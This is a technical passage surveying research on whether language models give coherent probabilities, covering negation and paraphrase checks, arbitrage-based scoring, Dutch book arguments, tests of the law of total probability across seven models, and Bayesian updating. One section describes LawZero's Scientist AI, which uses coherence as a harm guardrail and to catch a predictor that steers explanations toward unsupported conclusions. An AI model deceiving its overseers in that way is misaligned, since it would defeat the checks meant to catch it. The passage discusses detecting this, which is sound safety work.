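In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using such checks to evaluate models on questions whose answers can't yet be verified. They wrote 380 forecasting questions, with 1,220 variants, for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They excluded questions that resolved before 2025 in case the models had seen the answers in training. Of the 380 questions, 175 were paired with their negations. Another 50 asked for forecasts at five dates between 2025 and 2040. Some quantities, such as the number of people who have ever walked on the Moon, can only rise, so a forecast for them that falls from one date to the next is inconsistent. Both models failed even simple checks such as negation.

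Fluri and colleagues scored each check on its own scale from 0 to 1, which made it hard to compare a negation error with a monotonicity error or to add them together. Their negation score measured how far the probabilities of A and "not A" were from summing to 1, so forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 got the same score as forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01. In the second pair, the forecast for "not A" is 1%, while the forecast for A implies it should be 11%.

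Paleka and colleagues replaced these scales with the amount an arbitrageur could gain. Andrews and Sarkar keep such a profit finite by capping the stakes. Paleka and colleagues instead let the price move as the arbitrageur trades, and set the payment by the logarithmic score. Someone who moves the forecast for an event from $p$ to $r$ gains $\ln(r/p)$ if the event occurs and $\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}$ if it does not. The arbitrageur replaces the whole set of forecasts with the coherent set that maximizes the worst-case total gain.

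Take forecasts of 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, and let the arbitrageur move both to 0.5. If the event occurs, the forecast for it has got worse and the forecast for its negation has got better:

$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}=\ln\frac{0.25}{0.24}\approx 0.041.$$

If the event does not occur, the two terms change places and the total is the same. No other coherent pair does better. Raising the forecast for the event above 0.5 would increase the gain if it occurs and reduce the gain if it does not, so the worst case would get worse. For any forecasts $p$ and $q$ of an event and its negation, the same reasoning gives

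$$\text{gain}=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

This is the improvement that the accuracy theorem guarantees under the logarithmic rule, so it is not on the same scale as the arbitrage profit per unit staked, which is 0.1 for this pair. The formula gives 0.010 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. If two wordings of the same question get answers of 0.7 and 0.4, replacing both with any common forecast from about 0.53 to 0.58 guarantees a gain. The largest guaranteed gain is 0.095, at a forecast of 0.555.

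Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the gain reaches 0.01, roughly the gain from forecasts of 0.5 for a statement and 0.6 for its negation. This threshold allows for small differences between runs, but they chose it rather than estimating it from each model's own random variation. It is also strict near certainty, where forecasts of 0.01 and 0.95 fail even though they sum to 0.96.

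Another measure compares a model with a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the world many times and reports how often each event happens. This forecaster's answers would be slightly incoherent by chance, and the measure is the number of standard deviations by which the model's incoherence exceeds the forecaster's average.

### Consistency and forecasting accuracy

Paleka and colleagues took questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated more from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers used GPT-4o to write the compound questions and a further model query to discard any that lacked the intended logical form. To avoid pairing unrelated questions, such as ones about SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest, they kept the pairs that a model rated most relevant to each other.

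The forecasters used eight models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, with and without written reasoning. Most answered 5,000 sets of related questions across ten checks, three of them on conditional probabilities. For each of the other seven checks, the table gives the share of sets that o1-mini failed and the correlation, across forecasters, between the size of the violations and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

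| Check | o1-mini fails, site questions | o1-mini fails, news questions | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Monotonicity | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction bounds | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Disjunction bounds | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Disjunction | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
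| "A or B" split into "A" and "B but not A" | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |

The model fails the equalities more often than the inequalities, as expected, since an inequality leaves room for error. Forecasters with larger negation errors were less accurate on the site questions but, if anything, more accurate on the news questions. Adding up all ten checks gave more consistent correlations with inaccuracy, 0.62 and 0.49. Two of the three checks on conditional probabilities had the strongest correlations, between 0.71 and 0.92, but the third had one of the weakest.

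General ability accounts for part of this link. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a standard exam-style test, correlated with Brier scores on the same two sets of questions at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for consistency. The researchers also excluded forecasters that did worse than a constant answer of 0.5, and they warn that the set of forecasters is small. The results support using consistency as a rough guide to which of several models forecasts best, at least when the score combines many kinds of check.

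Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a model more consistent also makes it more accurate. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks GPT-4o-mini a question and a related one, such as its negation, replaces the two answers with the arbitrageur's coherent pair, and returns the new answer to the original question. This does not guarantee coherence. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The repair pairs each wording with the next, so the first two become about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ. Repeating the repair several times made the forecasts more consistent on the check it used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their results on other checks.

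For forecasts that nobody can mark for years, they also published 3,000 sets built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028.

### A pull towards one half

Some violations follow a pattern that one simple mechanism could produce. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, brought over a method from psychology, in which the researcher combines several judgements into an expression that must equal zero. Two of their eight expressions are

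$$Z_1=P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B),$$
$$Z_3=P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B).$$

They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half concerned politics and society. The average of $Z_1$, which has two positive and two negative terms, was close to zero. Expressions with one more positive term than negative, such as $Z_3$, were above zero, and those with two more were higher still. People show the same pattern. The larger models in each family had smaller deviations, but none was coherent.

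Zhu and Griffiths also asked the models each question five times. The answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. People's judgements again show the same inverted-U pattern.

Their preferred explanation is the *Bayesian Sampler*, a model of human judgement. It supposes that the mind holds a coherent probability $\theta$ for each event but can't read it directly. It draws $N$ imagined cases, counts the $x$ in which the event happens, and combines the count with a prior expectation that favours neither side. With a prior of strength $\beta$, the estimate is $(x+\beta)/(N+2\beta)$, which on average equals

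$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta+\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With eight cases and $\beta=1$, the average answer is $0.8\,\theta+0.1$, which is a fifth of the way from $\theta$ to one half. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.5 for rain, 0.2 for wind without rain, and 0.7 for rain or wind. The average answers are then 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, so $Z_3$ is $0.50+0.26-0.66=0.10$ instead of zero. Every answer includes the same added 0.1, and because $Z_3$ adds two answers and subtracts only one, one 0.1 is left over. In $Z_1$ the added amounts all cancel. The variance of the estimate is proportional to $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is largest at one half, and this explains the upside-down U.

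The negation check cannot detect such a pull toward 0.5 on average. If an event's probability moves up from 0.3 to 0.34 and its negation's moves down from 0.7 to 0.66, the two still sum to one. With the same pull, the probabilities in a three-way partition would sum to 1.1. A tester who used only negations would conclude that this system was coherent apart from noise.

An older theory, in which random errors corrupt the reading of a coherent probability, predicts much the same pattern, and Zhu and Griffiths say their results don't distinguish it from the Bayesian Sampler. They favour the Bayesian Sampler because next-word prediction can be rewritten, under simplifying assumptions, as averaging over possible explanations of the text so far. One of those assumptions is that the model's output matches the probability it has inferred. A system that answered 0.5 to everything would also produce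 the pattern in the expressions, though not the variation between answers.

### GPT-5 and human judges

Zhu and Griffiths suggested that the pattern is inherent in models trained to predict the next word. GPT-5 did not show it in an experiment that Imannezhad and colleagues ran in November 2025. They used data from an earlier study, conducted shortly before the 2020 presidential election, in which Americans judged how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win various states and combinations of states. Each person made 78 judgements. GPT-5 answered the same items 553 times, each time in the role of one participant, with that person's age, gender, education and home state in the prompt.

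| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in "Trump wins" plus "Biden wins" for one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error in the sum over the four outcomes in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| Judgements that rate "A and B" above A or above B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Judgements that rate "A or B" below A or below B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

The probabilities of the four possible outcomes in two states must sum to one. If every answer were pulled all the way to one half, they would sum to two, an error of 1, so this pull can't by itself explain the human figure of 1.25. GPT-5's sums were almost exact, yet nearly one in five of its conjunctions was incoherent with its other answers. For example, a judge could give Trump 0.30 and Biden 0.70 in Michigan, then give 0.32 to Trump winning both Michigan and Missouri and 0.68 to the other three combinations together. Both sets of answers sum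 to one, but Trump can't be more likely to win both states than to win Michigan.

In 37% of the cases where people broke the conjunction rule, they rated "A and B" as more likely than A and also more likely than B. GPT-5 almost never made this double error. Imannezhad and colleagues compare GPT-5's pattern with an early "quantum" theory of judgement, which holds that thinking about one event changes how a person judges the next, and which rules out double errors. They concede that GPT-5 may have made too few errors to support the comparison.

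The near-perfect sums are partly due to the procedure. GPT-5 could see its seven most recent questions and answers, and the six questions about single states came at the start, so whenever it judged Biden's chances in a state after Trump's, it could still see its earlier answer. Users who ask the two questions in separate conversations may get less consistent answers. The fallacy rates, on the other hand, may overstate incoherence, because they count an excess of even one percentage point, and the researchers did not estimate how often random variation between answers would produce one.

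GPT-5's training data also included the result of the 2020 election, although it was instructed to answer as if the result were unknown. Imannezhad and colleagues therefore repeated the task for 100 of the roles with the 2028 election and unnamed candidates. The rates fell further, to 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions, so exposure to the 2020 result doesn't explain the low rates.

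### Noise, confidence and double negation

Two systems can differ in consistency for reasons unrelated to their judgements. Li and colleagues designed their study of Jev and Qwen3.8-27B to separate several of these reasons. Of their 160 texts, 100 are pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The other 60 are medical research questions with passages that support "yes", support "no" or are inconclusive. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked one multiple-choice question per text about which label applied.

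Jev's average error on the 480 negation pairs was 0.064, against 0.293 for Qwen's token probabilities. To find out how much of Jev's figure was noise, Li and colleagues asked it everything twice. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the two answers to "the label is X", and $n$ and $n'$ the two answers to "the label is not X". The noise floor is the average over all pairs of

$$\frac{|(s+n)-(s'+n')|}{\sqrt2}.$$

If the answers were 0.70 and 0.33 the first time and 0.66 and 0.35 the second, the sums are 1.03 and 1.01, and the pair contributes 0.02/√2, or 0.014. The division by √2 is there because the difference between two noisy sums varies √2 times as much as one noisy sum does. What remains is the error that a coherent system with the same random variation would show. (The correction is exact for bell-shaped noise and approximate for Jev, which rounds to two decimals.)

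Random variation does not explain the incoherence of either Jev or Qwen. Averaging the two answers to each question would have reduced an error due to noise by nearly a third, but Jev's error was still 0.063 after averaging, far above its noise floor of 0.013. The noise floor for Qwen's token probabilities was 0.006 on the 20 texts that Li and colleagues repeated.

Confidence is harder to rule out as an explanation. A system that answers close to 0 or 1 has little room for error in the sum, so it can look more coherent just because it is more certain. Li and colleagues compared Jev with Qwen's token probabilities on the 253 pairs where the two gave nearly the same probability to "the label is X". Jev's error was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, a gap as wide as before the matching. Jev's error did shrink as its answers became more certain, from 0.142 near one half to 0.018 near the extremes. But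 *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* shows that greater certainty does not always bring greater coherence. Fine-tuning raised its smallest image model's average top probability from 0.64 to 0.86, and the tuned model violated the partition check by more than the untuned one at every level of confidence.

Qwen's verbalised probabilities had a smaller average error, 0.122, but they were crude, since 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05. Their sums were off by more than 0.1 in 12% of pairs, compared with 19% for Jev's, but these errors were much larger than Jev's. Average error and the number of failures can therefore rank two systems differently.

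Double negatives could also have caused the errors. "The label is not contradiction" is close to a double negative, and a model might read it backwards. But when Li and colleagues removed the two labels of this kind, Qwen's token error rose to 0.385, so misread double negatives were not the cause. Qwen did worst on the plainest label, which asks whether the first sentence implies the second. It gave this an average probability of 0.11 and its negation only 0.42, though the two should sum to 1.

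Jev's three separate yes/no probabilities for the labels sum to 1.14 on average, and its probability for "X or Y" is 0.137 lower than the sum of its probabilities for X and Y. A uniform pull towards one half would produce both errors. It would raise the average for single labels, which should be one third, and lower the average for pairs, which should be two thirds, by the same amount. Jev's average is 0.047 too high for single labels and 0.043 too low for pairs. But its average for "not X", which should also be two thirds, is almost exactly right. A uniform pull can't explain that, so the wording must matter too.

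Jev's yes/no and multiple-choice answers for the same label differ by 0.091 on average. Rescaling the yes/no answers to sum to one does not reduce the difference, which becomes 0.096. A threshold that works for one format may therefore not work for the other.

The study has no paraphrase check, but Li and colleagues cite an independent audit of Jev in which rewording a question changed the answer by as much as the probabilities of an event and its negation missed summing to 1. In their own data, "not X" and "Y or Z" describe the same event, yet Jev's answers to them differ by 0.060, about the size of its negation error. Much of that error may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to wording rather than a specific difficulty with negation.

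### Incoherence in the best-calibrated estimator

A well-calibrated model can still fail in these ways. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou collect several checks in a benchmark called CoherenceBench and apply them to a model's confidence in its own answers. Their monotonicity check uses two-step questions, such as "Where was the wife of this composer born?" The easier version names the wife and asks only where she was born. A model should be at least as confident on the easier version.

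One study compared three ways of measuring confidence in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of 16 sampled replies that agree was the best calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.251, against 0.778 for verbalised confidence and 0.700 for token probabilities. It also showed the most visible violations of monotonicity, with lower confidence on the easier question in 31% of cases. Verbalised confidence had the fewest violations, at 4.9%, because the model reported near-certainty on almost every question, so choosing a measure by monotonicity alone would have selected the worst calibrated of the three.

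The 31% probably overstates incoherence. A share of 16 replies has a standard error of up to 0.125, so when a model is equally confident on both questions, chance alone will often give the easier one a lower share. Matta and colleagues point out that drawing more replies made the differences between paraphrases larger, which suggests that those differences are not noise. But they don't estimate how many monotonicity violations noise alone would produce.

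The easier question also contains new information. A model that misidentifies the composer's wife as a famous singer may give a confident answer about where she was born. If the question instead gives her real name, and the model has little information about her, low confidence is reasonable. A single probability measure can fit both answers because the model treats the questions as being about different people. A cleaner test would keep the information fixed and change only the event.

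Matta and colleagues conclude that common ways of improving calibration leave structural violations unchanged, but their detailed results are more mixed. Telling a small Llama model to think step by step reduced its calibration error by 22%. The gap between its confidence in a two-step answer and the product of its confidences in the steps also shrank, by 41%. Training another Llama model on human preferences improved its calibration slightly but widened that gap by 15%.

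Researchers trained a model with a penalty for giving probabilities that allow a Dutch book, using four types of logical relation. It became more coherent than a model trained to minimise the Brier score, including on material unlike its training data. The earlier ArbitrageForecaster corrected a model's answers after it gave them, and brought no reliable gains beyond the check it used, so training the model itself may work better.

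## Conditional probabilities and updating on evidence

Many questions include a condition, such as how likely the home side is to win if it rains. The answer is a *conditional probability*, written $P(A\mid B)$ and read as "the probability of A given B". It must be consistent with the probabilities of the events themselves, and de Finetti derived the exact requirement by pricing bets.

### Bets with a condition

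A ticket on a home win given rain pays £1 if it rains and the home side wins, and nothing if it rains and the home side doesn't. If it stays dry, the buyer gets a full refund. A system that assigns probability 0.6 to a home win given rain should treat £0.60 as a fair price for this ticket.

Suppose the system also gives 0.5 to rain and 0.2 to "rain and a home win". An opponent can then make three bets that together win £0.10 in every state:

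| Outcome | Buy "rain and home win" at £0.20 | Sell "home win given rain" at £0.60 | Sell 0.6 of a ticket on rain for £0.30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, home win | +0.80 | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Rain, no home win | −0.20 | +0.60 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Dry | −0.20 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.10 |

The profit is the difference between $P(A\mid B)\,P(B)$, which is 0.30 here, and $P(A\text{ and }B)$, which is 0.20. If the second number were larger, the opponent would take the other side of all three bets. The system is therefore safe only if

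$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B).$$

Dividing both sides by $P(B)$ gives the textbook definition of conditional probability, which works whenever $P(B)$ is above zero.

### Changing probabilities over time

The system quotes all three of those prices at the same moment, so they don't determine what probability it should give to a home win later in the day, once it has seen the rain. According to *Bayes' rule* for updating, also called conditionalisation, a system that learns B and nothing else should adopt its old $P(A\mid B)$ as its new probability for A. A system can have coherent probabilities both in the morning and in the afternoon and still break this rule.

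The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument, published by Paul Teller in 1973, for the rule that a system should respond to evidence by adopting its earlier probabilities conditional on that evidence. Suppose a system gives 0.5 to rain and 0.6 to a home win given rain, but will lower its probability of a home win to 0.4 if it sees rain. In the morning, an opponent who knows this sells the system a £0.60 ticket that pays £1 if it rains and the home team wins, and is refunded if it stays dry. If it rains, the opponent buys the ticket back for £0.40 and makes £0.20. If it stays dry, the opponent makes nothing. To profit either way, the opponent also sells the system a £0.10 ticket in the morning that pays £0.20 if it rains. The opponent then makes £0.10 in total whether or not it rains.

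The main objection, which David Christensen pressed, is that this loss comes from a disagreement between probabilities held at two different times, and disagreement isn't always a fault. If a wife gives 0.6 to a home win and her husband gives 0.4, an opponent can sell her a ticket that pays £1 on a home win for £0.60, buy the same ticket from him for £0.40 and keep the difference. The couple is certain to lose money, but neither is irrational. Armendt defends Dutch book arguments on the grounds that they expose someone who values the same thing in two ways. This defence is strongest when that person holds both valuations at once.

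The argument also seems to prove too much. Someone who expects to be overconfident about driving after an evening's drinking is vulnerable to the same kind of bets, but she shouldn't avoid them by adopting that overconfidence now. And the opponent has to know in advance how the system will change its probabilities. No set of bets guarantees a profit against someone with no settled way of responding to rain.

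This last difficulty matters less for a language model. Its parameters normally stay fixed after training, so "learning that it rains" means receiving a prompt that mentions rain. An opponent can therefore try the prompt on a copy of the model beforehand.

### The law of total probability

A football team's star striker is fit with probability 0.7. The team wins with probability 0.8 if he plays and 0.3 if he doesn't. These numbers fix the overall probability of a win:

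$$0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.3=0.65.$$

In general, if exactly one of the possibilities $z_1,\dots,z_K$ must be true, then

$$P(X)=\sum_k P(z_k)\,P(X\mid z_k).$$

This is the *law of total probability*. It follows from the product rule above and from the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up.

Suppose that a model, asked directly, gives the team a 0.75 chance of winning. One can measure the gap between 0.75 and 0.65 in *log-odds*, the logarithm of a probability divided by the probability of the opposite:

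$$\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}-\ln\frac{0.65}{0.35}=1.10-0.62=0.48.$$

This difference is the *residual*. Log-odds give more weight to differences between very small or very large probabilities, so doubling a probability of 1% counts for about as much as raising one third to one half. When both answers are close to one half, they differ by roughly 2.5 percentage points for every 0.1 of residual.

### Seven models and an unstated cause

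In October 2026 Potash used the law to test seven models. Each item contains records and a *latent variable*, which the records don't state and the model has to infer. In one item, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful newspapers are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the model sees how often each newspaper has been right before. It must give the probability that the plant will close, the probabilities that one newspaper is careful and that it is careless, and the probability of closure in each of those two cases. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The probability of closure is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, which makes 0.307 overall.

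Potash put every question in a separate call to the model, so that no answer could influence another. The items come from four families:

| Family | Records that the model sees | Latent variable |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports on a claim, with the past accuracy of each source | Whether one source is careful or careless |
| Diagnostic | An inspection log for a faulty machine | Which of three faults the machine has |
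| Causal | Counts of outcomes with and without a treatment | A factor that affects both treatment and outcome |
| HoVer | Reports on the linked parts of a complex claim | Whether the linking part is true, or whether a source is careful |

The last family takes its claims from HoVer, a set of fact-checking problems, and replaces the real names with invented ones so that models can't answer from memory. All families except the causal one come in two versions. The full version states every probability needed for the calculation, while the qualitative version uses words such as "usually". Potash kept only items whose correct answers lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because coherence is too easy when the answer is close to 0 or 1.

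The average residual, ignoring its sign, ranged from 0.08 to 0.37 on the 90 items with a latent variable to average over:

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
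| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by the parts averaged 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6.1 points for Haiku. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus were clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but the test could not distinguish between GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus.

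The middle columns of the table use the questions in three wordings, which separate persistent conflicts (residuals of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, say) from instability (0.4, 0 and −0.4). To estimate the two parts, Potash first computes the variance of the residual across wordings, $\sigma^2$, averaged over items. Its square root is the rewording noise. An average over three wordings still contains noise with variance $\sigma^2/3$, so he subtracts that from the mean square of the item averages $\bar r_i$:

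$$(\text{persistent residual})^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\sigma^2}{3}.$$

A noisy but coherent model should have a persistent residual of about zero. Four models have intervals that exclude zero, including GPT-6.1 Sol, whose noise is low enough to make a small persistent conflict detectable. The estimate for Opus is zero, but its interval includes GPT-6.1 Sol's value. DeepSeek is almost exactly coherent on most items, but on a few it is far off in every wording. Its persistent residual exceeds its mean residual because squaring gives extra weight to these large errors.

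These estimates come from only 57 items in a single-author paper by Potash, and the models ran at different levels of reasoning effort. The finding that some models have persistent conflicts is therefore better supported than the ranking of the models in the middle of the table.

No fixed correction would remove most of the persistent conflicts, because their direction changes from item to item. On average, Haiku's direct answers were somewhat higher than the implied ones, and Gemini's were lower. Vague wording was not the main difficulty, because the residuals were much smaller on some qualitative items than on others. On the qualitative fault-diagnosis items, the mean residual was 0.11 for Haiku and 0.08 for Gemini. On the qualitative HoVer items, where the target claim is true only if all its linked parts are, it was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini.

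The causal family tests a slightly different calculation. In one item, technicians charged batteries slowly or fast, and used slow charging mostly on batteries from a newer production line, whose batteries lasted longer anyway. Among the batteries charged slowly, 59.8% kept their capacity. If technicians charged *all* the batteries slowly, only 52.6% would. The second figure averages the results for each production line, weighted by the line's share of all batteries. The models' direct answers almost always matched their own averages, but on one item DeepSeek and GLM each gave the frequency in the records, although both had every part of the correct calculation right.

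Potash also compared coherence with accuracy, since every item has a known correct answer. Within each model, larger residuals were associated with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was two to five times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1. Part of this link is arithmetic, because when a direct answer and an implied answer are far apart, at least one must be far from the correct answer.

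The residual can show that a pair of answers is unreliable, but not which of the two to trust. When the two answers conflicted badly, the implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. Over all cases, the implied answer was closer less than half the time for every model, so breaking a question into parts does not generally improve accuracy.

Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used 9 to 18 times as many. These models differ in many other ways, and hard questions may produce both long reasoning and large residuals, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. He did not vary any model's effort setting,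 so the result doesn't establish how more effort would affect coherence.

### Why Scientist AI needs the two answers to agree

The nonprofit LawZero wants to build an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, called Scientist AI, in detail. The core of Scientist AI is a *Predictor*, a network trained to give each statement its probability under Bayes' rule, conditional on all the training data.

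The Predictor can answer a question directly, which Bengio and colleagues compare to fast intuition and describe as "potentially incoherent". Alternatively, a second component, the *Explainer*, can generate statements that might account for the facts. The Predictor then estimates how likely each statement is to be true and how likely the answer would be if it were, and the system averages the results. The law of total probability requires the two methods to give the same answer.

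A disagreement between the direct estimate and the average over explanations could affect safety because the system uses the Predictor's probabilities as a guardrail. The system withholds an output if its predicted probability of harm exceeds that of doing nothing by more than a set amount. Under a simpler rule with a fixed limit of 1%, an action would pass with a direct estimate of 0.5% but fail with an average over explanations of 2%.

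Consistency also matters for detecting deception. Bengio and colleagues worry that a Predictor might offer convincing explanations while steering towards conclusions they do not support. They argue that the probabilities of such an explanation's parts must conflict somewhere, and that the training objective penalises these conflicts. They acknowledge that this can work only for knowledge the system can put into words. The penalty would also miss a Predictor whose direct answers and explanations are wrong in the same way.

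LawZero's argument concerns a system trained for consistency, and Potash's seven models had no such training. But his results suggest that capable models are not automatically consistent. A developer who built a similar system from Gemini or DeepSeek would start with inconsistencies that repeated sampling does not remove.

### Updating on medical records

A more direct way to test updating is to give a model some evidence and ask for a probability, then give it more evidence and ask again. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) did this in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, using 767 patient records from a well-known diabetes dataset. They split each patient's measurements at random into two groups. The model saw the first group, for example one pregnancy and a glucose level of 106, and gave a probability of diabetes. It then saw the rest in a second turn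 and gave a new probability.

They also asked how likely the second group of measurements would be if the patient had diabetes and if the patient did not. With these answers Bayes' rule fixes the new probability. If the first probability is 0.3 and the measurements have probability 0.6 with diabetes and 0.2 without, the new probability should be

$$\frac{0.6\times0.3}{0.6\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}=0.56.$$

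The average squared difference between the model's new probability and the calculated one was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent of seven models. The other six, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranged from 0.11 to 0.25. Pal and colleagues take the square root of the highest figure, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to get a mismatch of about 50 percentage points, although in their abstract they report average differences of up to 30%. Taking the square root exaggerates the typical gap when a few gaps are very large. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability after the extra evidence predicted the diagnosis less well than the one before it.

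Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompts, which asked whether the profile "would be classified as diabetic" and told the model to answer T or F. Pal and colleagues took the token probability of T as the model's probability of diabetes. But a model that puts a patient's risk at 60%, and classifies everyone above 50% as diabetic, should give T a probability close to 1. The researchers also asked for probabilities in words, but the models often refused. The probabilities of the measurements are even harder to elicit, because any exact combination of values is very unlikely and Bayes' rule depends on the ratio between two such small numbers.

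All seven models are also old, and newer work finds improvement only in some respects. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that, in a courtroom-style persuasion game, models updated more on stronger evidence and the order of the evidence had only a partial effect. The models departed from Bayes' rule even when the prompt told them to follow it.

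A correct current probability doesn't guarantee a correct update. Say one person has seen an unfamiliar coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen it land heads twenty times in forty. Both may assign heads a probability of 0.5. If they began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, one more head should raise the first person's probability to 0.60 and the second's only to 0.51.

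Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used coin tosses to measure how much evidence lies behind a model's answer. They gave nine open models either a full record of tosses or a summary of the counts, then added new tosses and compared the influence of the old evidence with that of the new. If someone believes the order of tosses is irrelevant, 64 old tosses should count as much as 64 new ones in either format. The models gave the 64 old tosses the weight of 20 to 53 new ones when shown the record, and 9 to 151 when shown the summary. The largest models did no better than the smallest. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the range narrowed to 58 to 67.

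### The martingale test

The forecaster that gives the football team a 0.65 chance of winning expects to hear whether the striker is fit. With probability 0.7 the news will raise the forecast to 0.8, and with probability 0.3 it will lower it to 0.3. The average of these future forecasts is 0.65, the same as the present one. This follows from the law of total probability when the forecaster updates by Bayes' rule. A forecaster that expects its forecast to rise on average should already have raised it.

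A sequence of forecasts with this property is a *martingale*. One test is whether a forecast predicts its own next change. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) fits a straight line that predicts each change in belief from the current belief. A slope of zero is consistent with Bayesian updating. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further, and a negative slope means that the system over-reacts and later reverses itself. Noise alone can produce a negative slope, because a lower answer usually follows one that is too high by chance. To correct for this, the researchers estimate the slope using the previous belief in place of the noisy current one.

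Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the test to evidence that a model generates itself. In their example, a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients, and a language model fills in the other 50. The invented results contain no new information about the drug, so the model's forecast for the 100th patient, averaged over many invented sets, should equal its forecast for the 51st.

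Falck and colleagues gave models up to GPT-4 simulated data, such as 50 coin tosses, and had them generate more. They compared the results with those of a Bayesian calculation on the same data. Most models stayed within the range expected by chance over 25 further tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but models strayed more often over 100. Departures from this range appeared even in short runs when the data followed a bell curve or consisted of short descriptions of patients' symptoms.

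Long runs are a harsh test because a model has more chances to slip out of the task. If it has a 1% chance of doing so at each step, the chance of at least one slip is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues make this point and therefore concentrate on short runs and large violations.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had two small open models answer the same question repeatedly, showing them their earlier answers each time, and recorded the token probability of every option at each step. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities drifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of earlier answers with five that the model had given independently removed most of the drift. Training the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones reduced it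 further.

Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. A system's forecasts can also form a martingale even if it learns nothing. This happens if it never changes its forecast, or if it picks an answer at random and then repeats it forever. In the second case, if it picks "yes" with probability 0.6, its next forecast is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, so the average is still 0.6.

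Less drift does not bring better calibration either. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of 0.107 when asked directly. The error rose to 0.197 with repeated answers and five starting answers, even though the drift had shrunk, and fell to 0.067 only after the additional training.

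## Choices between bets and the Ellsberg paradox

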